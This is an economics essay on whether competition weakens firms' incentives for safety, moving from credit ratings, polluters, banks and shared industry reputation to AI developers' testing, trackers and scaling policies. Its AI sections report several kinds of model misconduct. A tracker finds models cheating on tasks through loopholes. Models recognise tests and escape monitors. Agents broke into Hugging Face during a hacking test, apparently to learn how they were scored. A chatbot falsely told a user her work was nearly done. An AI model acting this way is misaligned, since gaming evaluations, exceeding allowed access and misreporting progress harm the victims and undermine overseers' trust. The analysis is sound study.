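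Fixing the price seems to have prevented competition from doing harm in English hospitals, because patients and their doctors wanted good care. But in New York it removed an honest way for garages to attract drivers and left them to compete partly on leniency. Thanassoulis (2022) suggests that specialisation might help. In his model of competition and misconduct, a market with many small firms is not vulnerable to misconduct if they respond to entry by finding niches. A garage that specialised in old Volvos would give their owners a reason to return even after a failed test.

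### A third credit-rating agency

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, from AAA for the safest down to D for those in default. The company that borrows usually pays for the rating, while investors, who lose money if it is too generous, use it for free. Agencies charged investors until the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. By 2008 Standard & Poor's (S&P) was charging companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, or $212,500 for a $500 million bond.

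Companies want high ratings, but a high rating is useful to them only if investors believe it. An agency's need to keep investors' trust should therefore discourage it from inflating ratings to please the companies that pay it. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested whether this was still true after a third major agency arrived.

S&P and Moody's had long dominated the credit rating market. Their smaller rival Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, which allowed Becker and Milbourn to compare them. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea and road transport.

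The two established agencies gave more generous ratings where Fitch grew. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−, for about one company in five. This fell to about one in nine after allowing for lasting differences between companies and changes in their finances. The ratings also became less useful for judging the risk of default. Where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P considered speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered safe enough to be "investment grade", compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share.

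Becker and Milbourn give two reasons to doubt that hard-to-predict defaults, rather than competition from Fitch, explain the inaccurate ratings. Companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, and uncertainty wouldn't explain why ratings rose. Shopping around for the most generous agency is also an unlikely explanation. S&P and Moody's rated practically every corporate bond sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the company paid, so a company couldn't escape a bad rating from them by hiring Fitch.

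Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the same market in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no evidence of inflated ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries that could affect both Fitch's market share and the ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, finds that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also finds that pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to win business with generous ratings.

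A second agency may help even if a third does harm. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2008 study by Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips, who found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began competing with the established agency, A.M. Best. Becker and Milbourn conclude that reputation works best with a modest amount of competition, which resembles Bar-Isaac's result. The comparison between the second and third agencies is only suggestive, however, because they entered different markets.

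The study also cannot separate the effect of Fitch's size from the effect of its similarity to the other agencies. Fitch used the same letter grades as S&P, and in 2005 a leading bond index began to count its ratings equally with those of the other two. Investors had a third agency and more reason to treat it as a substitute. All three agencies benefited because investors may wait ten or twenty years to learn whether a rating was right.

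### What polluters lose

Companies that pollute are a simpler test, because most of their victims are not their customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, compared the loss in polluters' share value with what the law made them pay. Any loss beyond that amount would reflect damage to reputation. According to a summary of the same name by Mirova, an investment manager, they collected 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured share returns over two days around the first press report of each.

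The companies' share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties, and companies that faced larger penalties lost more value. Most of the punishment seems to have come from the law and very little from customers. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed its result. With newer data, they found smaller falls in share prices, and the part of the loss due to reputation was again too small on average to distinguish from zero.

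Companies that mislead their own investors fare much worse. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* applies a similar method to false accounts and finds that the loss of reputation is more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. If such a company's shares fall by $100 million, about $67 million is lost reputation and $9 million is legal penalties, while most of the rest corrects a share price that was too high. Lenders and investors can demand better terms from a company that has lied to them, but people who live beside a polluted river have no business to withdraw from the polluter.

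The pollution studies have limits. Karpoff and colleagues had records of fines for only 148 of the violations, and an average near zero can hide large losses at a few companies. Customers sometimes punish companies for harming others. In 2020 the economists Lint Barrage, Eric Chyn and Justine Hastings reported that BP's petrol stations in the United States sold 4.2% less fuel in the month after BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and that their margins fell by 2.9 cents a gallon. Petrol differs little between brands, so drivers who were angry with BP could easily switch. Close substitutes can therefore strengthen the penalty if enough customers care about outsiders. Even so, BP's lost sales were tiny compared with the tens of billions of dollars that the spill cost it in clean-up, fines and compensation.

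### Banks and the value of a licence

Bank customers often have little reason to care how safe their bank is, because governments insure most of their deposits. The bank keeps the profit if a risky loan pays off, but if the bank fails, the insurer covers much of the loss, and other banks or taxpayers may end up paying. A bank's main private reason for caution is that failure would end its future profits.

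In 1990 the economist Michael Keeley argued that competition had weakened this restraint in the United States. A banking licence is valuable when the law keeps rivals out, and a bank that fails loses it. Regulators had relaxed the limits on competition over the previous decades, so licences were worth less. Keeley found that large banks with more market power held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less to borrow from uninsured depositors, who do have reason to watch for risk. His argument has the same form as the reputational condition, except that the bank stands to lose its licence instead of its good name, and its fallback profit is zero.

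John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in 2005 that this account left out the borrowers. A business that pays 12% interest keeps little of an ordinary profit, so it has more reason to gamble on an extraordinary one than a business that pays 6%. They argued that when banks compete to lend, interest rates fall, borrowers take fewer risks and more of them repay, which makes the banks safer.

David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo combined the two effects in 2010. Lower rates make each loan more likely to be repaid, but they also reduce the interest on good loans, which a bank needs to cover losses on bad ones. Suppose a bank has no capital of its own, lends out deposits that cost it nothing and recovers half of any loan that goes bad, and that defaults triple in a bad year. If it charges an interest rate of r, it can survive defaults on up to r/(r + 0.5) of its loans.

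| Interest rate on loans | Defaults in a normal year | Defaults in a bad year | Defaults the bank can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8% | 24% | 19% |
| 8% | 4% | 12% | 14% |
| 3% | 2% | 6% | 5.7% |

The bank survives a bad year if it charges 8% interest. It fails at 12%, because its borrowers gamble, and at 3%, because it earns too little to absorb even a few defaults. Lower rates reduce defaults only up to a point, since some businesses will always fail through bad luck, but competition can keep cutting the interest margin until almost nothing is left.

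In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, interest rates fall as more banks enter, and the risk of bank failure can fall at first and then rise. Risk can follow the same pattern in Bar-Isaac's model, but for a different reason. In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, the early improvement comes from borrowers becoming more cautious and doesn't require any depositor to leave a risky bank. The later rise in risk depends on loans not all going bad together. If they did, there would be no good loans to cover the losses, and competition would make banks safer throughout, as Boyd and De Nicoló argued. The model varies only the number of banks, since their loans are perfect substitutes.

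Testing these ideas is difficult because a thriving town attracts both banks and borrowers. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explains that the ideal experiment would randomly vary the barriers to new banks between otherwise identical markets. Carlson, Correia and Luck's *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* describes a nineteenth-century American rule that came close to this. Anyone opening a national bank in a town of more than 6,000 people needed twice as much capital as in a smaller town. The rule made entry more expensive in towns just above the line than in otherwise similar towns just below it.

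In the published version, Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) found that where barriers to entry were lower, banks lent more and the local economy did better, but the banks also took more risk and were more likely to default. The federal government did not yet insure deposits, so insurance can't explain the result. It supports Keeley more than Boyd and De Nicoló. It also casts some doubt on the idea that the first few entrants make banking safer, because towns of that size can't have had room for many banks. But the study compares only easier entry with harder entry, so it can't show how risk changes across the whole range of competition.

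Evidence from Spain shows that the measure of competition matters. In 2013 Gabriel Jiménez, Jose Lopez and Jesús Saurina found support for Martinez-Miera and Repullo's curve when they measured competition by market concentration. When they instead measured banks' power over their loan prices, the results fitted Keeley's argument better, since banks with more such power had fewer bad loans.

Competition can also make a banking system safer without making any one bank more careful. In *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability*, Carlson and Mitchener studied American banks in the 1920s and 1930s, when some states let banks open branches and others did not. Branches increased competition, which drove weak banks out of business. This may explain why states that allowed branches had fewer bank failures, even though some researchers had found that banks with branches were individually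 more likely to fail.

### When one firm's accident hurts them all

A bank failure can frighten depositors at sound banks, and one firm's accident can similarly hurt other firms in its industry. Baniak and Grajzl (2012) give several examples in *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects*. Contaminated spinach from a single American farm caused a lasting fall in sales of all bagged spinach. The deadly gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, damaged the public's view of the whole chemical industry.

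Suppose shoppers can't tell one grower's spinach from another's. Careful washing costs 10 cents a bag, and each unwashed bag costs the industry an expected 45 cents in future profit, because an outbreak would put people off all spinach. The growers would be better off if they all washed. But a grower with a fifth of the market bears only a fifth of the loss, or 9 cents, so it doesn't wash. With four equal growers, each bears just over 11 cents and washes. If the law also made growers pay compensation worth 6 cents for each unwashed bag, the net cost of washing would fall to 4 cents, and growers would wash in an industry of up to eleven equal firms.

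Entry is more damaging here than on Chen and Riordan's wheel, where the incentive to pay for safety per customer did not depend on the number of firms. Similarity can make the problem worse, because shoppers are more likely to blame every seller if the products look the same, as parents apparently did with toys in 2007. A farm's name on the bag would help only if investigators could trace an outbreak to its source and shoppers remembered the result.

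In Baniak and Grajzl's model, each new accident also does more damage than the last, because the public is already alarmed. Suppose a careless firm has a 10% chance of an accident each year, which precautions would eliminate. The first accident in the industry costs every firm $2 million, the second another $4 million and the third another $6 million. A firm's precautions then save it an expected $200,000 in reputational losses, plus $20,000 for every other firm that is careless.

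If precautions cost $295,000 a year more than they save in compensation, and the industry has twelve firms, seven will take precautions and five will not. A firm with five careless rivals protects $300,000 by taking precautions, slightly more than their net cost. If only four rivals are careless, it would protect $280,000, so it prefers to rely on the other firms' precautions. The firms are identical, so any five could be the careless ones. If the net cost were below $200,000, all twelve would take precautions, and if it were above $420,000, none would.

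The effect of entry depends on how much each firm in the larger industry would lose from an accident. If the number of firms doubled to 24 and each still lost as much, still only five would be careless. But firms in a crowded market usually sell less and so have less to lose. If each firm were half as large and lost half as much, while precautions cost the same, 20 of the 24 would be careless.

Legal liability makes precautions more attractive, but Baniak and Grajzl find that it doesn't always improve matters. Firms that worry about the industry's reputation may already take enough precautions, and liability can push them into precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. *Products Liability and Competition Policy when Firms Share a Collective Reputation* similarly finds that when customers know only an industry's average risk, having no liability can be better for society than strict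 liability. It also finds that under some legal rules, limiting the number of firms always makes society better off.

Established firms would welcome the conclusion that their industry should have fewer competitors, much like the guilds and engineers Kranton described. Tracing accidents to the firms that caused them would also restore each firm's incentive to invest in safety, without giving firms more power to raise prices.

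Industries can also try to police themselves. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The companies mostly had local monopolies, so they could share their failings without losing customers to each other. The chemical industry responded to Bhopal with a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to improve their safety and environmental performance. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were improving more slowly than comparable non-members. At the time, the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation and leave the expensive work to others.

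## How the mechanisms apply to AI developers

How much an AI developer would lose in a scandal depends partly on how easily its customers could switch to another company's models. Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies can send requests to hundreds of LLMs and easily change models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that some new models there took business from competing ones, while others mainly attracted new users. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced that early analysis with a larger one that adds data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

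### Rival models as substitutes

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous version fell almost as much as use of the new one rose. Use of leading models from OpenAI and Google fell very little. Customers apparently saw the two versions of Claude as close substitutes for each other, but not other companies' models as close substitutes for Claude. Six months later, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a large share of the market within a week, helped by at least one coding app that offered it free, but the trend in use of its main rivals didn't change. These comparisons cover only the 20 days before and after each launch, so they would not capture customers who took longer to switch.

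No model is the most popular for every job. Demirer and colleagues found that usage in programming, health and marketing was about as concentrated as if two or three companies shared it equally, and that a single company dominated translation. The market as a whole was less concentrated. The number of organisations making models rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, but a customer who needs a model for one kind of work may still have only a few serious options, like the customers on Chen and Riordan's wheel.

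The number of serious competitors has grown more slowly than that. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the Herfindahl–Hirschman index for LLM services fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is equivalent to going from 2.2 equal-sized firms to 4.8.

The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Du, using other data, estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold and argues that competition replaced technology as the main cause in May 2024. But falling prices don't prove that margins are thin, because the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen too. Customers have also kept moving to better models, so the average price they paid per token changed little during 2025.

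The pressure on prices is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so more than 20 companies may offer the same one. Closed models are available only from their developer and its partners. Weighted by usage, prices changed in 10.5% of weeks for open-weight models and 0.9% for closed models. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude 4 Sonnet, a closed model, at almost exactly the price of its predecessor.

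Open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet their share of OpenRouter usage fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a shorter version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published in 2026, still puts the price gap at about 90%. The technical gap had become small by December 2026, when Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale.

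Customers who pay this premium must be getting something that benchmarks don't measure, or must find it hard to leave. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) emphasises switching costs, such as a user's accumulated chat history, which doesn't move easily to another provider. Switching costs can't be the whole explanation on OpenRouter, where changing providers is unusually easy. Demirer and colleagues suggest that customers may also care about brand, privacy and support.

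Demirer and colleagues also estimated that when one host of an open-weight model cut its price by 1%, its usage rose by about 1.1%. This estimate measures switching between sellers of the same model, and OpenRouter's software, not customers, made some of those switches. It therefore doesn't show how readily customers would switch between competing AI developers.

The share of businesses on Azure using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those using more than one still sent over 90% of their work to a single model. Almost all the popular models on Azure were OpenAI's at the time, so a business's two models may have been both from the same developer. A business that does have a second supplier ready can leave the first much faster after a scandal, which lowers the first supplier's fallback profit even if the business had hardly used the second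 before.

Rapid changes in which companies and models lead the market also weaken the incentive. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February. A good reputation is worth less to a company that may soon fall behind anyway. In the earlier example of the AI developer, the losses after a scandal were worth $120 million, four times the saving from testing less. If the risk of falling behind lowered the discount factor from 0.8 to 0.5, those losses would be worth $30 million, equal to the saving.

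Closed models from different developers are therefore fairly good substitutes but far from identical, so their developers can probably still charge enough to earn a profit margin they could lose. Companies that host the same open-weight model are much closer to the identical burger stands and have little margin to lose.

### What buyers can find out

Most public information about the safety of AI models comes from the companies that sell them. In early December 2026, the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own tests, which showed how much safety information buyers had lacked. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on 0.8% of its tasks, meaning it exploited a loophole to score well without doing the work. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7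 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Customers who judge a developer by one of its models could easily draw the wrong conclusion about another. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on most of its tasks, but two other Google models were the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the AI reads. Attackers succeeded against those two models in under 3% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia.

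Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top". A better score could win customers straight away. But, as with the restaurant grades in Los Angeles, the score may improve more than what it measures, because developers could train their models to behave well in situations that resemble the tests.

AI models can be harder to inspect than kitchens. Kitchen staff can clean up for an inspector only if they know one is coming, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the International AI Safety Report that models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them. Models may also cheat in tests without being caught. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses another AI model to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

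Developers have begun to let outsiders examine their models more closely. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. A rival has the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, but two rivals that expect to test each other again may be lenient.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would carry out assessments inside the company. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These evaluators can see things that no customer could learn from using a model, such as how carefully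 a company supervises AI agents that work on its own research.

Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Examiners can usually count on a regulator to order changes, but METR can mainly publish its findings, so the threat of publication depends on somebody reacting. Developers also decide which evaluators to let in, and this may give them a little of the influence that bond issuers have over rating agencies, even if the evaluators are intent on staying independent.

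### Whether customers act on it

It is too early to know whether Gray Swan's results will change what businesses buy. The premium for closed models shows that many customers will pay for something besides benchmark scores, and safety could be part of it. But reliability, habit and better support would produce the same premium. Fradkin also found that use of a new model stabilizes within weeks of its release, so customers may have made their choice before independent testers have published much.

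Insurance could make the information easier to use. An insurer that covers losses caused by an AI agent risks its own money, so it has a reason to study the agent more carefully than most customers would. If it expects a 1% chance of a $1 million loss from one agent and a 3% chance from another, it must charge at least $10,000 for the first and $30,000 for the second. An office manager could then compare the premiums without reading a safety assessment.

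*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes an emerging market for insuring AI risks. AI companies promise to cover some of their customers' legal costs, and start-ups and established insurers such as Munich Re sell policies for AI risks. When the paper was written, it was too early to tell whether this had made anyone more careful. Premiums also reflect only the losses that somebody has insured, so they leave out harms to outsiders that nobody would have to pay for.

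### Faster releases

The clearest accusation that competition has reduced testing is against OpenAI. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces a Financial Times article that relied on eight people familiar with the company's tests. The article reported that some testers had less than a week to test o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

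OpenAI had also promised to test specially trained versions of its models to find out how much they could help someone, for example, make a virus spread more easily. It had done so only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. A former member of its technical staff criticised the company for testing near-final versions of its models instead of the ones it released. People familiar with the matter blamed competition from companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

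OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster, that the near-final versions were "basically identical" to the released ones, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply is reasonable in principle, since in the pressure cooker example, too, better methods both shortened the tests and reduced the risk. But if testing finds faults at a steady rate, as it does in that example, a one-week test would have to find them 26 times as fast as a six-month test to leave the same risk.

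That comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. The short deadlines applied to some testers, who may not have done all of its testing, and OpenAI already knew a lot about o3 from similar earlier models. Still, automated tests are best at finding problems that somebody has thought of, and the person who needed two months with GPT-4 was presumably looking for other kinds.

The article is good evidence that people close to the tests felt rushed by competition. It can't show how long OpenAI would have tested if it had fewer rivals, or if their products were less similar to its own. Since GPT-4, the number of rivals had grown and their products had become more similar to OpenAI's. Developers also don't always hurry. For example, OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

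More frequent releases could also reduce testing even if each developer's profit stayed the same. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests have to keep up. If a full set of tests costs $30 million and a developer releases a model every three months instead of every six, it has half as long to earn back that cost. Automating the tests is a sensible response, but skipping the slow ones is cheaper.

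### Promises that depend on competitors

Under the same framework, OpenAI normally requires strong safeguards before it releases a model that could make severe harm much easier to cause. If another leading developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that the adjustment clause drew criticism.

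Suppose someone who wants help with a weapon can try two equally capable models from different developers, whose safeguards work independently. The table shows the chance that at least one model helps.

| | Rival's safeguards stop 50% of attempts | Rival's safeguards stop 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safeguards stop 90% | 55% | 11% |
| Developer's safeguards stop 99% | 50.5% | 2% |

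Better safeguards reduce the danger by 9 percentage points if the rival is careful but by only 4.5 points if it isn't, which is still a large benefit. One developer's spending on safeguards therefore does less for the public when a careless rival offers a model that would serve a misuser about as well, whether or not ordinary customers find the models similar. This argument applies only to deliberate misuse. If the danger is that a developer's own AI agents might cause damage, a careless rival adds to the damage, and that doesn't justify the developer adding more.

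Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to delay a new model if its safeguards weren't good enough, whatever its competitors did. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and adds that this had not yet happened.

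In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change too. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had become dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to meet some of the future requirements, such as protecting its models against the most capable foreign intelligence agencies. Firstpost reported that the company also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

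The new policy still allows for delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic kept these commitments in an appendix on competitors when it revised the policy in July 2026.

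Both kinds of competition make these promises less likely to apply. As rivals' models catch up, Anthropic is no longer well ahead. As more rivals develop highly capable models, it becomes less likely that all of them are demonstrably safe. If each rival independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all of them met it would be 64% with two rivals but only 33% with five. The promises to delay don't cover a market in which several developers are similarly capable and at least one is careless, which is where the race models predict the most danger.

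Anthropic's earlier approach had some success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. Anthropic also found that it could afford the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 against help with chemical and biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most of these frameworks were still voluntary. Companies copy each other's safety measures, at least while the cost is moderate.

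Critics saw the change as a broken promise. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about. The organisers cited the February decision among their reasons. By 24 November they had counted over 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The list is evidence that Anthropic's reputation suffered among people who follow the subject closely, but it does not show whether its customers care.

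By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, all these promises are reliable only to the extent that breaking them would hurt the company. Anthropic abandoned a commitment when it expected keeping it to become expensive, but it did so openly, which at least lets customers and critics respond. A company that never withdraws a promise may still soon stop honoring it once it no longer serves the company's interests.

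### After an accident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards its policy required for models it used heavily internally. Safety experts had made a similar complaint in February.

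Under the reputational condition, customers will punish a failure like this only if they think it makes OpenAI's products worse for them or they care enough about the victim. The break-in happened during an internal test, and the victim was another company. A business that used OpenAI's models to summarise contracts might have found the news alarming but still had no practical reason to leave.

To measure the punishment, researchers would need to compare customers' usage or contracts before and after the break-in with those of similar customers of other developers. Public user totals don't allow that comparison. OpenAI announced in late September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from over 800 million a year earlier. Users clearly hadn't left en masse, but OpenAI might have grown even faster without the break-in. User totals are also a poor measure of the large business contracts that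 are probably most sensitive to security.

The legal response is easier to see. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit can be expensive even if no customers leave, so its cost counts as legal liability rather than lost reputation. When companies polluted, legal penalties accounted for nearly all of the fall in their share prices. The same could be true of AI developers when the people harmed aren't their customers, though one lawsuit can't establish that.

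Customers seem quite tolerant of AI errors even when the errors harm them. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), based on interviews, found that errors made little difference to how people used AI if they also felt it let them do more. Rhonda, who runs a small business in the United States, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly assured her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. A German lawyer kept using AI for translation although she found its mistakes very hard to spot.

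These people had felt the benefits of AI, so they are the most likely to forgive it. The study also concerns everyday errors rather than serious accidents. But its finding fits the case in Bar-Isaac's model where every firm can sell the unsafe product. A customer who knows that all chatbots make things up gains nothing by leaving one after a mistake. Customers would have more reason to leave if they could see that a rival was much better, as Gray Swan's results suggest some are.

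Switching costs make leaving harder still, but their effect on the incentive to invest in safety is uncertain. In the earlier example, a developer earned $50 million with a good reputation and $20 million without one. Its customers had a one-in-four chance of discovering poor testing, which left it indifferent between testing properly and cutting corners. If switching costs raised the lower profit to $35 million, the expected loss from cutting corners would halve, and the developer would cut the testing. But customers who find it hard to leave also pay more while the developer's reputation is good. If that raised the higher profit to $65 million, the developer would be indifferent again.

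### The safety that doesn't sell

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has argued that competition threatens the kinds of safety that don't help a product compete. Developers have good commercial reasons to stop an AI agent from deleting a customer's files, but much weaker ones to check whether it could help a stranger build a weapon, or to supervise agents that no customer will use.

A developer might have two possible safety projects that cost $10 million each. One would make its agents cheat less and bring in $15 million of extra profit. The other would prevent $100 million of expected harm to outsiders but bring in only $1 million. The developer would fund only the first. If its rivals' models became closer substitutes, the first project might win more customers and be worth $20 million, while the second would still be worth only $1 million. Competition would then improve the developer's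 score on a public tracker without protecting the people most at risk. If the law made the developer pay for 10% of the harm to outsiders, the second project would be worth $11 million and the developer would fund it.

Those who think that safety sells can reply that the two projects are often the same. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently trying to find out how they would be scored, which is close to the cheating that Gray Swan measures and that customers dislike. A developer that tried to please customers by training its agents not to cheat might also have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on the tracker less than five months after the break-in, though that doesn't show whether customers, regulators or embarrassment prompted the improvement.

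Developers have also invested in safety that customers had little reason to request. According to Bengio and colleagues, several released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Fear of regulation, concern for the industry's shared reputation and their leaders' convictions could all explain this. Dafoe's argument allows for developers having some concern for outsiders, but it implies that this kind of safety will be the first to suffer when competition gets tougher. The reported cuts in OpenAI's tests for biological misuse are consistent with that.

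Some safeguards put customers off. A filter that blocks dangerous questions about chemistry will sometimes block a harmless one, and the chemist who asked it may try a more permissive model, like the drivers who preferred lenient garages. Anthropic's policy allows exemptions for trusted users, which reduces the problem for customers who can prove they have a good reason to ask. This is better than weakening the filter for everyone, but checking who deserves an exemption also costs money.

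### Which models fit best

The costs that the Financial Times described (outside experts, specialised data, engineers and computing power) are mostly the same however many people later use the AI model. Economic models that treat safety as a fixed cost therefore fit AI testing better than those in which it adds to the cost of each sale. This weakens the case that the entry of new firms will at first strengthen the incentive to invest in safety, because Bar-Isaac's model does not produce that result when safety is a fixed cost. The main exception is monitoring how customers use an AI model, because that cost depends on the number of users.

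The models hold the size of the market constant, but the market for AI has been growing extremely fast. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that businesses' spending on direct access to AI models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. By Du's measure, the equivalent number of equal-sized firms rose 2.2-fold in three years. On Chen and Riordan's full wheel, entry doesn't change the margin, so each firm's incentive to pay a fixed cost would stay the same if the market also grew 2.2-fold. On Salop's circle, entry lowers the margin too, so the market would have to grow almost fivefold to keep the incentive the same. Growth may so far have offset the effect of entry on the incentive, provided that profits haven't fallen and the cost of proper testing hasn't risen. It would stop doing so if it slowed while companies kept entering.

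Whether developers compete on price or quantity is less clear. Closed developers rarely change the price of a model and compete mainly by releasing better ones, which should favour the kinds of quality that customers notice. This is a little like competition between hospitals with fixed prices, except that developers set their own prices and could start a price war at any time. A shortage of computing power can also limit how many customers they serve, as the quantity models assume. The hosts of open-weight models are much closer to firms that undercut each other on price, and they inherit whatever safety the original developer built in.

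Most of the reputation models leave out the people who would suffer most from a catastrophe, and the race models leave out customers who might reward a careful developer. For a developer deciding how long to test for biological misuse, the losses from delay and the threat of legal liability probably matter more than the risk that customers would leave.
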